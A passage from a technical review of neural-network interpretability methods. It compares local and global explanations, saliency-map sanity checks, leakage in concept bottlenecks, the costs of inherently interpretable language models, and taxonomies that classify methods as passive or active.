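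Users can still draw some conclusions. If the model is linear, all the methods reveal its behaviour exactly. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the network on many nearby inputs. To check whether a feature matters within a distance δ, one can try n random values and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and if the output changes by at most L per unit of input, it detects a real effect with probability

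1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. This remedy, like query-based extraction, gathers information about the network by running it on chosen inputs, but it answers only one local question.

Other impossibility results support the same conclusion. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could plausibly be computing. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and neither Shapley values nor anchors are informative if it could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative under further conditions, so a user who knows more about the model can learn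 more from them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

These results count against many local explanations, but they do not favour global ones in general. SpRAy groups similar attribution maps, but someone still has to change the suspicious pixels to find out whether they affect the output.

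### Which questions are easier to answer globally

Sufficient reasons support firmer conclusions than attributions, but finding a short one can be very hard. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz compared how hard it is to answer local and global versions of the same questions. Their *global sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. For the pegasus network, this set consists of *horse*, *wings* and *pegasus*.

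In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can always answer in polynomial time, and "hard" means that probably none can.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy locally, hard globally | Easy for both | Equally hard |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Easy locally, hard globally | Hard locally, easy globally | Hard for both, but easier globally |
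| Is this feature redundant? | Equally hard | Hard locally, easy globally | Hard for both, but easier globally |
| Is this feature necessary? | Easy for both | Easy for both | Easy locally, hard globally |
| How often does the output stay the same if only these features are fixed? | Equally hard | Easy for both | Equally hard |

For a linear model, the weights and the input's values show how much each feature contributes to one prediction, so a program can rank the features and keep the most important ones. A global explanation has to hold for every combination of input values, so it can't rely on a ranking computed from one input.

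For trees and networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find for the whole model than for a single prediction, because the whole model has only one minimal set. A program can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, in any order. For a network with n features, this takes n calls to a network verifier, though each call may be slow. A single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and the order of removal determines which one the program finds.

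This does not make global explanations more informative. A global sufficient reason lists the features that matter but doesn't show how they combine. The set *horse*, *wings* and *pegasus* would be equally correct for a network that accepted only descriptions with all three. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) also note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the strict definition often produces a set containing nearly every feature, because the set must include any feature that matters for even one input.

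They therefore study a relaxed version. A set of features is scored by the probability, averaged over random descriptions, that the output stays the same when those features keep their values and the others are redrawn. If all 16 assignments are equally likely, the pegasus network's score is 78.1% with no features fixed, 81.3% with *horse*, 87.5% with *horse* and *wings*, and 100% with all three relevant features. Fixing another feature never lowers the global score.

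When explaining a single prediction, fixing one more feature can lower the chance that the network gives the same answer. The network accepts a random description 87.5% of the time. For a description that contains only *horse*, fixing *horse* as present lowers the chance of acceptance to 75%, but also fixing *wings* as absent raises it to 100%. A program that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore go wrong on local explanations, but not on global ones. Bassan and colleagues prove that when the inputs come from a fixed data set, a program can find a minimal global set of features in polynomial time, even for a neural network, while the local task remains hard.

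The guarantee then covers only the data set. With a threshold of 75%, the minimal set for the pegasus network is empty, which is as uninformative as the surrogate "accept everything".

Rule extraction seeks conditions that guarantee a particular class for every input that meets them, which is a stronger kind of global explanation. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) instead analyses conditions that every input in a class must meet, and leaves a systematic study of the stronger kind to future work.

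### Testing explanations by prediction

A direct way to settle the dispute would be to measure how well each kind of explanation helps people or programs predict the network's output on new inputs. One group would get a global explanation, and another would get local explanations of about the same total length. Both groups would then predict the outputs for inputs without explanations, including some rare inputs.

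For programs, fidelity on new inputs is already half of this test. For example, Persia and Ozaki's extracted rules produced a different output from the network on 5.8% of inputs. A fair comparison would also require scoring a program that had only local explanations and counting the inputs that none of them covers.

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) combined integrated gradients with TCAV, so that concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" get scores both for a single image and for a whole class. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network and a few example predictions. One group got no explanations, another got global ones, and a third got global explanations and a local one for each image.

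| | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy on all images | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Accuracy where the network was right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Accuracy where the network was wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |

Global explanations alone did not help and may have done slight harm. Adding local ones raised accuracy by 17 percentage points over global ones alone, and participants who saw both also agreed more often about what the network would do. But the improvement was small and not statistically significant on the 11 images that the network got wrong, which are the ones an auditor most needs to predict.

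We cannot rank the two kinds of explanation from this experiment, because no group received only local ones. The test also favoured local explanations, because they explained the same prediction that participants had to guess. The method computed their scores from the network's response to that image, so the scores may have hinted at the answer. Schrouff and colleagues describe the design as inherently local and add that many of the images were unusual cases. Their global explanation was also a set of concept scores, so we can infer little from the result about how people would do with a complete rule.

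*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reduces the risk that an explanation gives away the answer. In one of its tests, people see an explanation for an input and then predict the model's output for a changed version of that input. LIME helped people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data, and prototype-based explanations helped them predict outputs for changed inputs in both tables and text. According to the summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), none of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped people who studied 16 explained text examples and then predicted new cases without explanations. Participants rated a combination of several explanations among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions, so preference ratings cannot replace tests of what people can predict with an explanation.

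## Whether to explain a network afterwards or build interpretability in

A passive method explains a trained network without changing its performance, but the explanation may be wrong. An active method builds the explanation into the network, which may reduce accuracy or require more computing power, and the explanation may still be less faithful than it appears. The choice depends on how often and how badly each kind of method fails, and researchers have measured some of these failures.

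### Saliency maps that survive a scrambled network

The best-known evidence against passive methods comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map must change when the learning disappears. They ran two tests:

- *Random weights.* Take a trained network and overwrite its weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. Recompute the map at each stage and compare it with the original.
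- *Random labels.* Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Compare its maps with those of a network that learned from the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient with respect to the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the image, and its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. A doctor using such a map to check what a network had learned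 from X-rays might see little more than the outlines of the X-ray.

For a photograph of a bird, the scores from integrated gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the input still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The pegasus network shows how this can happen. For the description "horse, wings", multiplying weights by inputs gives −1 for each of the two features present and 0 for the others. If the weights are replaced with the random values 0.4, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, the scores become 0.4, −0.7, 0 and 0. Both explanations highlight *horse* and *wings*, because an absent feature scores 0 whatever its weight. In the same way, a white digit on a black background stands out in the map of almost any network.

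These results are evidence against particular methods, though Adebayo and colleagues did not offer them as "a verdict on existing methods". Some passive methods avoid this failure. Rules extracted by querying a network, for example, depend on its outputs, so they change when scrambled weights change the outputs. But passing the tests does not guarantee that a method's explanations are accurate. Plain gradients passed, and a feature's gradient can be 0 even when the output depends on that feature.

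*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the failures reported in earlier sanity checks. When an image contains a single object, a saliency map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test, because they highlighted the object that determined the label and their maps for a random network looked clearly different from those for the trained networks. The study still accepts that an explanation independent of the network is useless for debugging it.

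*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that, in the original results, some methods produced maps that looked alike for the trained and random networks but differed on a numerical measure. Whether a method fails therefore depends partly on the images and the measure of similarity, and nobody has a correct map to compare with.

### What building it in costs

A strict concept bottleneck predicts only from its listed concepts, so it loses accuracy when the list omits something the task needs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a hybrid that adds an unnamed channel beside the concepts, which recovers performance by letting part of the prediction bypass the explanation. Wan and colleagues report a consensus among general surveys that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency, but that consensus is not itself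 measured evidence of the trade-off.

Measurements for a large language model come from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their team, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. The score of each candidate token is a sum of three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

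The named part draws on more than 33,000 concepts, and training it required concept labels for over a trillion tokens of text. The unnamed part draws on three times as many concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder is what the other two parts do not capture.

The table gives average scores on standard benchmarks, seven for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

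| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues stress that the base version of Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models' average, even though those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap varies widely by model. Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 but trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. After instruction tuning, it is 21 points behind LLaDA, another diffusion model (one that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right). The models differ in both training data and compute, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

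Smaller models allow a cleaner comparison. Madsen and colleagues trained them with and without the concept layer, on the same data and over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. For models that write from left to right, the best achievable loss L fell with compute C approximately as

L ∝ C^(−0.060) without the layer, and L ∝ C^(−0.070) with it.

Madsen and colleagues are cautious about reading this as evidence that the concept models catch up as compute grows. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, which puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage and exaggerates the improvement with scale. The result is still evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, but it comes from the model's developers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

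It is less clear how much interpretability the layer adds. By the developers' measure, the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the output scores before instruction tuning, and the remainder accounted for the rest. But this figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, and for each token the layer can combine 32 named concepts with 128 unnamed ones. A model that drew 10% of its scores from named concepts and 80% from unnamed ones would reach 90% on this measure. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

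More of the model can be explained in a weight-sparse transformer, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. At a fixed size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both circuit size and predictions. But OpenAI's researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit. The researchers consider it infeasible to train an interpretable model of frontier capability this way.

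The difference in overhead partly reflects how much each method explains. Steerling's concept layer explains the last step, from the model's hidden state to its next token. The billions of weights that compute the hidden state are as hard to read as those in an ordinary model, whereas sparse weights expose individual connections throughout the network.

### Built-in explanations that mislead

Accepting these drawbacks does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The scores in a concept bottleneck, for example, can carry information beyond the concepts they name, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose an image network scores *wings* at 0.82 when there is a barn in the background and at 0.78 when there is not. A person reads both scores as "wings present", but a label predictor that receives the raw numbers can use the difference to detect the barn, which is not on the list of concepts. If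 someone then corrects *wings* to 1 by hand, the correction also removes the information about the barn, and the prediction may get worse for a reason unrelated to wings.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment that demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones with only two concepts active. Knowing only whether an image shows a 3 or a 4, for example, determines the answer for those two digits but leaves a guess for the other eight, half of which are odd. If all digits are equally common, that gives an accuracy of 60%. But with *soft* concepts, which are scores between 0 and 1, the label predictor reached high accuracy from uninformative concepts, and leakage persisted even with empty ones. Soft scores preserve some of the image's structure. A 9 shares strokes with a 4 and a 0 does not, so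 a score for "4" can help to separate other digits even when it stays far below 1.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information about the label y that the soft scores ĉ add to the *hard*, yes-or-no concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the hard concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains given the soft scores as well. If the soft scores add no information about the label, the two are equal and leakage is 0.

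Leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly lower performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second predicts the final label better, the scores are leaking. Leakage also makes interpretability appear to sacrifice less accuracy than it does, because part of the bottleneck's accuracy comes from hidden information.

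*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) argues that rounding every score to 0 or 1 may not remove all leakage. It recommends training that explicitly reduces the information the concept scores share with one another. Concept embedding models try to regain accuracy by giving each concept a richer representation than a single score, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to amplify leakage.

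*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) separates the two stages completely. An existing multimodal model describes the image in several captions, and the classifier works from those captions. Because the method does not retrain the captioning model, that model cannot learn to encode the classifier's labels in its wording. However, the captioning model is itself a large opaque network, so the step from image to words remains unexplained.

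Steerling-8B has a related problem. Its training penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but the measured overlap almost doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the developers' scale. Its concepts also worked poorly as controls at first. When the researchers steered the model after the main training run by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly they were pushed. The researchers associate this failure with less frequent concepts. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency. Steering did about as well only after further training that included steering.

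The weak point of prototype networks such as ProtoPNet is the similarity score, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found can differ from the similarity people see. The displayed patches are still the ones the network compared, but a viewer may be wrong about why they matched. One remedy is to change a patch's colour or texture and recompute the score to see which features affect it.

Sparse circuits are also open to doubt. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces OpenAI's main results but presents evidence that searching for the smallest working circuit can return circuits that were not really present in the model. Earlier work had shown that similar searches can achieve good performance on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. A small working circuit is therefore weak evidence by itself of how a model works, for the same reason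 as a saliency map that barely changes when the weights are randomized.

OpenAI's researchers have stronger evidence for one of their circuits, which tracks how deeply the brackets in a piece of code are nested. The circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so they expected long lists to dilute the signal. The complete model did close long nested lists wrongly, and dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is hard to explain if the circuit is an artefact of the search. But they studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple.

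### Where the trade-off is a myth

The best support for Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate comes from tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as the criminal records and census data modelled with short rule lists. Other data with meaningful features support the claim less well. Decision trees performed worse than networks on tasks such as Wu and colleagues' intensive-care records, and Benamira and colleagues' rules for genetic data were too numerous to read. Rudin herself would keep a neural network for images.

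The claim is unproven for large language models. Even if the Rashomon set of a language model contains an interpretable member, that model could require too much compute to be practical, and needing 100 to 1,000 times the compute comes close to that. OpenAI's researchers also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The evidence from Steerling-8B supports the weaker claim that a partly readable output layer need not carry a penalty that grows with scale.

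Passive explanations are also limited because many different models can perform equally well. Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfect explanation describes just one of these models, and another training run might have produced a network that works differently. They cite work in which the same feature received attributions of opposite sign in models of nearly identical accuracy. This is a serious problem for a biologist who hopes to learn about genes from a network, but it matters less to an auditor, who wants to know about the particular network in use.

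### Who can choose, and what would settle it

Only someone who can train a network can choose to build interpretability in. The main training run of Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours on 320 GPUs, in addition to the work of labelling the text. A hospital that licenses a model, or a court that has to judge one, can only explain the model it receives. Without access to the weights, it can do so only by running the model on chosen inputs. Outsiders can benefit from active methods only if developers adopt them, by choice or because a customer or a law requires it.

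The bridges between sparse and dense models partly solve this problem for anyone who has the dense model's weights. In one trial, OpenAI's researchers changed a sparse model's unit that tracked whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Because sparse training takes so much compute, the researchers suggest using it only for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of requests.

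A decisive comparison would hold both compute and task performance equal. Researchers would train an ordinary network and an interpretable one on the same data with the same compute, each from several random starts. If both did equally well, interpretability would have required no extra compute and no loss of performance. If not, the researchers would give the interpretable network more compute until the scores matched, and report how much more it needed. They would then take the built-in explanation and the best passive explanation of the ordinary network, both of the same length, and measure how well each predicts its own network's behaviour. The tests would have to include inputs that the networks get wrong and cases in which the researchers have changed a feature or a hidden unit.

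Existing studies meet some of these conditions. OpenAI's researchers compared circuits in sparse and dense models with equal loss but very unequal compute. Madsen and colleagues held the data and the underlying architecture fixed, but their interpretability measures apply only to models with a concept layer, so they cannot be used to evaluate passive methods. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has a more suitable design. It trains one architecture of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs, with one dense version and versions at four levels of sparsity up to 90%. It repeats comparisons over three random starts. The same design could answer the question for sparse networks if it also matched the versions on task performance and scored their explanations by what they predict.

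## Whether query-based rule extraction is passive or active

Query-based extraction is passive because the learner runs the trained network without changing its weights, but Persia and Ozaki call their version active. They agree with Zhang and colleagues about what such a method does and differ only in terminology, but calling it active can mislead readers about what the method requires.

### One method, two labels

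Zhang and colleagues reserve "active" for methods that "change the network architecture or training process for better interpretability". Their survey appeared a year before Persia and Ozaki's paper and so doesn't cover it, but by the survey's definitions, Persia and Ozaki's method is passive, global, rule-based and pedagogical. The most similar method in the survey is Trepan.

Persia and Ozaki cite this survey, and in the next sentence they place their technique in the "global and active approach that explains the already trained model as a whole". They contrast it with "changing the network architecture for interpretability (passive)". Their descriptions match those of Zhang and colleagues, but their labels are reversed.

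| | Explains a trained network as it is | Changes the network to make it easier to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Passive | Active |
| Persia and Ozaki | Active | Passive |

Persia and Ozaki also change the meaning of "local" in the same sentence. They use it for explanations "through feature studies or correlation", which describes the type of explanation rather than how many inputs it covers. A feature study can be global. TCAV's scores, for example, cover whole classes.

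The reversal could mislead anyone who looks up the method. In the survey's table, the only global active method that produces rules is tree regularisation, which requires control over training. A hospital that licenses a finished network could conclude from the word "active" that it cannot use query-based extraction, although the method suits users in its position.

Persia and Ozaki give no reason for their wording. Their "active" may come from *active learning*, in which a learning program picks the examples it wants labelled instead of receiving a fixed set. Blum and colleagues, including Ozaki, call their choice of queries "a form of 'active learning'", and the title of Ozaki's 2024 overview begins with "Actively Learning". In that sense the learner is active whether or not the network is changed. But the opposite of an active learner is one that takes the examples it is given, not a network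 with a new architecture, so this would explain only half of the reversal, while a simple mix-up of the two terms would explain both halves.

### Querying is a kind of access

A method that queries the network can still be local. LIME and anchors, for example, run the network on inputs they generate and use the outputs to explain one prediction or a small group of them.

The pegasus network rejects the description "horse, wings". To explain the rejection, LIME removes words and runs the network on "horse, wings", "horse", "wings" and the empty description. The network rejects the first and accepts the rest. A rule learner could make the same four queries and get the same answers. LIME uses the answers to fit a linear model, which shows that *horse* and *wings* both count against this description. Because LIME only removes words, none of its variants contains *pegasus*, so the explanation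 cannot show that adding *pegasus* would change the outcome. A learner that extracts a rule for all descriptions has to test that case too.

Methods that read the weights can also be global or local. KT reads them to find rules for the whole network, while a gradient-based method uses them to explain the output on one input.

Zhang and colleagues come close to treating access as a separate distinction. They divide global rule extraction into decompositional and pedagogical methods, and note that attribution methods divide similarly into gradient-related and model-agnostic ones. But they use access only to subdivide particular categories, not as one of their three dimensions.

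Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, do give it a dimension, which they call portability. It measures how far a method depends on the model's internals, and it has three levels:

- *Model-agnostic* methods need only inputs and outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel's examples include LIME, which is local, and Trepan, which is global.
- *Model-specific* methods need the model's internal workings or a particular architecture, as gradient methods do.
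- *Hybrid* methods need some intermediate outputs but not the full architecture. DeepRED, for example, works backwards through a network and extracts decision trees that link the outputs of one layer to those of the next.

Persia and Ozaki's LRN\* is model-agnostic, while the automaton extraction of Weiss and colleagues is a hybrid. Both are global and passive, so the only dimension on which they differ is access to the network.

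### How much of the network the rules cover

The choice of variables also limits how global an extracted rule set is. Suppose someone studies the pegasus network with variables only for *horse*, *wings* and *barn*, and a program always sets *pegasus* to absent. The learner can then pose 8 descriptions, and the rule it finds, "horse, wings → false", is correct for all of them. Over all 16 descriptions, however, the rule wrongly rejects the two that contain *horse*, *wings* and *pegasus*, so its fidelity falls to 87.5%, which a reader could not tell from the rule alone.

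Persia and Ozaki's experiment does not have this problem, because their 204 variables are the network's own inputs. Blum and colleagues' experiment does, because a BERT model accepts any text but their template produces only 660 sentences. Their rules are global for those sentences, but semi-local for the whole model under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because they explain a group of similar inputs.

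Schwalbe and Finzel count an explanation as local if it is valid around one input or a group of inputs, and as global if it is valid for every valid input, with no category in between. By this standard, Blum and colleagues' rules are local, unless someone declares that the template's sentences are the only valid inputs. The practical answer is to state the domain along with the rules, for example "global for sentences of this form about ten occupations". A reader can check that claim, and it may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know about those occupations.

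### Søgaard's objections to the categories

Søgaard (2022) argues, more radically, that the categories themselves are faulty. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, he examines ten taxonomies, including that of Zhang and colleagues, and judges every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. He keeps the local/global distinction but redefines it, and he abandons the passive/active distinction.

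For Søgaard, a method is global if and only if it includes at least one *inductive function*. This is a step that takes a network w and a sample of inputs X and returns parameters v, chosen to minimise some objective:

v = arg minᵥ loss(v; w, X)

Every other method is local. The distinction depends on how a method arrives at its explanation, not on how many inputs the explanation describes. TCAV is global because it fits a boundary to a collection of examples, while gradients are local because they involve no fitting, even when averaged over a thousand inputs. Søgaard wants to avoid a common confusion, since the results of any local method can be aggregated into a summary of the whole model.

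His other dimension separates *backward* methods, which send gradients or relevance scores back through the network, from *forward* methods, which do not. Query-based extraction with random samples is global in this scheme because the learner in effect fits its rules to a sample, revising them to remove disagreements with the network on the sampled inputs. It is forward because the learner only runs the network forwards.

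Søgaard also concludes that a global method can at best be faithful up to some expected error ε, and only for inputs from the same distribution as its sample. This agrees well with the fact that Horn rules learned from random samples are only guaranteed to be probably approximately correct.

Søgaard's definition works less well for exact methods. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules derives its full rule list from the weights, without a sample. Taken literally, the definition makes NN2Rules local, although its rules cover every possible input. Query-based extraction would also count as local if a solver could answer every equivalence query exactly.

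LIME causes the opposite problem. It fits a linear model to a sample of variants of one input. Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive function, yet he lists LIME as local. He could reply that global methods typically need a *representative* sample, whereas LIME generates its own sample around one input. But then somebody has to decide which inputs the sample should represent, which brings back coverage, the criterion that the usual definition uses directly.

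Søgaard adds that people can apply local methods globally but not global methods locally. Extracted rules are a counterexample to the second claim. Once a learner has found "horse, wings → pegasus", the rule also explains why the network rejects the single description "horse, wings, barn".

### What Zhang and colleagues can answer

Søgaard objects to the passive–active distinction because "post hoc" has two meanings. Local methods are post hoc because they come after the network has processed an input, while global methods are post hoc because they come after training and add a training phase of their own. He concludes that any taxonomy that uses both the passive–active and global–local distinctions is inconsistent.

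This is a fair criticism of the term "post hoc", but it applies much less to "passive" as Zhang and colleagues define it. They ask whether a method requires a change to the architecture or the training process, and that question means the same thing for a gradient as for a rule set. Søgaard also describes the opposite of post hoc as a method that outputs its explanations jointly with the model's predictions, which many active methods don't do. For example, a network trained with tree regularisation outputs only its predictions, and someone still has to fit the tree.

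He gives two examples to show that the border is hard to draw. One is a probing classifier, a small model that learns to read some property from a network's hidden layer, which researchers could train during the network's last pass through the data. The other is TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples from checkpoints saved during training. By Zhang and colleagues' criterion, the probing classifier is active if its errors affect the network's weights and passive otherwise. TracIn is passive because it reads the checkpoints without altering the training.

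Søgaard also challenges them to name a passive method that does not give local explanations. Their own table lists more than a dozen such methods, including KT and Trepan, and query-based extraction is another.

Søgaard's objection to Zhang and colleagues' types of explanation is stronger. Examples and rules are forms that an explanation can take, whereas "hidden semantics" names the part of the network being explained, so the types can overlap. KT, for example, first finds rules for each hidden unit, which are "rules" in form and "hidden semantics" in subject. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they note that many local attribution methods could easily explain a hidden neuron instead of the output. Søgaard adds that the list is incomplete, since explanations can also consist of free text, for example. These objections don't affect how the final rules from query-based extraction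 are classified, because those rules connect inputs directly to the output.

Søgaard also found that six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and that the surveys classified four of them differently. For example, most of the surveys call LIME local, but one calls it both local and global. Zhang and colleagues can answer that scope is a continuum, so different surveys will divide it at different points. The six methods are also mainly attribution methods, and none extracts a set of rules for a whole network, so the count isn't evidence that the surveys disagree about rule extraction.

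Zhang and colleagues use their semi-local category inconsistently. They include anchors because one anchor covers a group of inputs, but they include integrated gradients and DeepLIFT because these compare the input with a reference that the user chooses. A reference changes the explanation of a prediction, but it does not extend the explanation to other inputs. Shapley values also compare the output with a baseline, the average output over all inputs, yet the survey lists them as local. It would be more consistent to reserve "semi-local" for explanations that cover several inputs and to call integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values local.

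### Methods on the border

Tree regularisation is harder to classify as passive or active than Søgaard's examples are, because it includes a step of each kind. The active step adds a penalty during training. The passive step then fits a tree to the trained network's outputs, which could be done with any other network.

Suppose a company trains a network with this penalty and offers it online, and an auditor who knows nothing about the penalty extracts rules by querying it. The company used an active method and the auditor used a passive one on the same network. "Active" and "passive" therefore describe how someone gets an explanation, not the network or the rules. Zhang and colleagues reasonably classify tree regularisation as active, because the penalty distinguishes it from ordinary tree extraction. A simple test for other cases is whether the network would have been different if nobody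 had wanted to explain it.

By this test, Persia and Ozaki's experiment is arguably partly active, because LRN\* needs a network that accepts "unknown" as an input value and they trained one for the purpose. But they added nothing to the training to favour simple rules, and medical records with gaps need some way to enter missing values anyway. They also describe the model they explain as "already trained". Blum and colleagues' experiment is clearly passive, since BERT and RoBERTa existed before anyone extracted Horn rules from them.

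A method that fine-tunes a trained network can be post hoc but active. Schwalbe and Finzel describe semantic bottleneck networks, which combine the first part of a trained network, an added layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, and a newly trained final part. They call this approach post hoc because it starts from a trained network, but they list it among models that explain themselves. The method is active because it produces a different network.

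Correctly labeling a method as passive or active does not guarantee its quality. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that researchers have taken faithfulness for granted with both intrinsic and post-hoc methods and could do so again with newer approaches.

### How other taxonomies divide the field

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reviewed eleven papers and found that they broadly shared only three distinctions, which he calls stage (before or after training), applicability (to any model or only to some) and scope. The papers often conflict on other distinctions. For example, one classifies DeepLIFT but not integrated gradients as perturbation-based, and another does the reverse. Persia and Ozaki's labels are also the opposite of someone else's.

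Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the three shared distinctions and adds others, such as how a method works, what it produces and in what format. A method can fall into several categories within one distinction. For example, LIME produces both a surrogate and feature scores.

| | Scope | Change to the network | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A scale from local to global | Passive or active | Only as a subdivision of some passive methods |
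| Søgaard | Global if the method fits something to a sample, otherwise local | Not used | Only indirectly, as forward or backward |
| Speith | Local or global | Ante-hoc or post-hoc, with "architecture modification" in a separate dimension | Model-agnostic or model-specific, for post-hoc methods only |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Local or global | Intrinsic, blended, self-explaining or post-hoc | Model-agnostic, hybrid or model-specific |

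Speith's scheme and Schwalbe and Finzel's both classify query-based extraction as post-hoc and model-agnostic, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues but not with Persia and Ozaki's label. Both schemes are less suited to tree regularisation. A regularised network isn't ante-hoc in Speith's sense, because people can't understand it directly as they can a small decision tree. It also doesn't fit Schwalbe and Finzel's blended models, which contain some transparent parts, or their self-explaining models, which output explanations. Both schemes therefore treat it as an ordinary network with a post-hoc tree, which leaves out the penalty. Zhang and colleagues handle this case better because they ask about changes to the network.

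The other two schemes are more useful for classifying methods by the access they require, but both apply this distinction too narrowly. Speith applies it only to post-hoc methods, and Schwalbe and Finzel hold that transparent and self-explaining models are always model-specific. Tree regularisation, an active method, requires control over training, but anyone who can query the finished network can fit a tree to it. Access is therefore worth recording for active methods too.

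The table below classifies methods by Zhang and colleagues' timing test and shows access in a separate column. For active methods, that column gives what a person needs after training to obtain the explanation.

| Method | Scope | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT, NN2Rules | Global | Passive | Weights |
| M-of-N | Global | Passive, except that it simplifies and retrains the network first | Weights and training data |
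| Trepan | Global | Passive | Queries, and the distribution of each feature |
| LRN\* | Global for the chosen variables | Passive | Queries |
| Horn envelopes of BERT models | Global for the template, semi-local for the model | Passive | Queries |
| L\* with regions of hidden states | Global | Passive | Queries and hidden states |
| Network Dissection | Global | Passive | Hidden units and labelled images |
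| TCAV | Global | Passive | Hidden units, gradients and examples of the concept |
| Anchors | Semi-local | Passive | Queries |
| LIME, sampled Shapley values | Local | Passive | Queries |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | Local | Passive | Gradients |
| Influence functions | Local | Passive | Gradients and training data |
| Attribution graphs | Local | Passive | Weights and hidden units |
| Tree regularisation | Global | Active | Queries |
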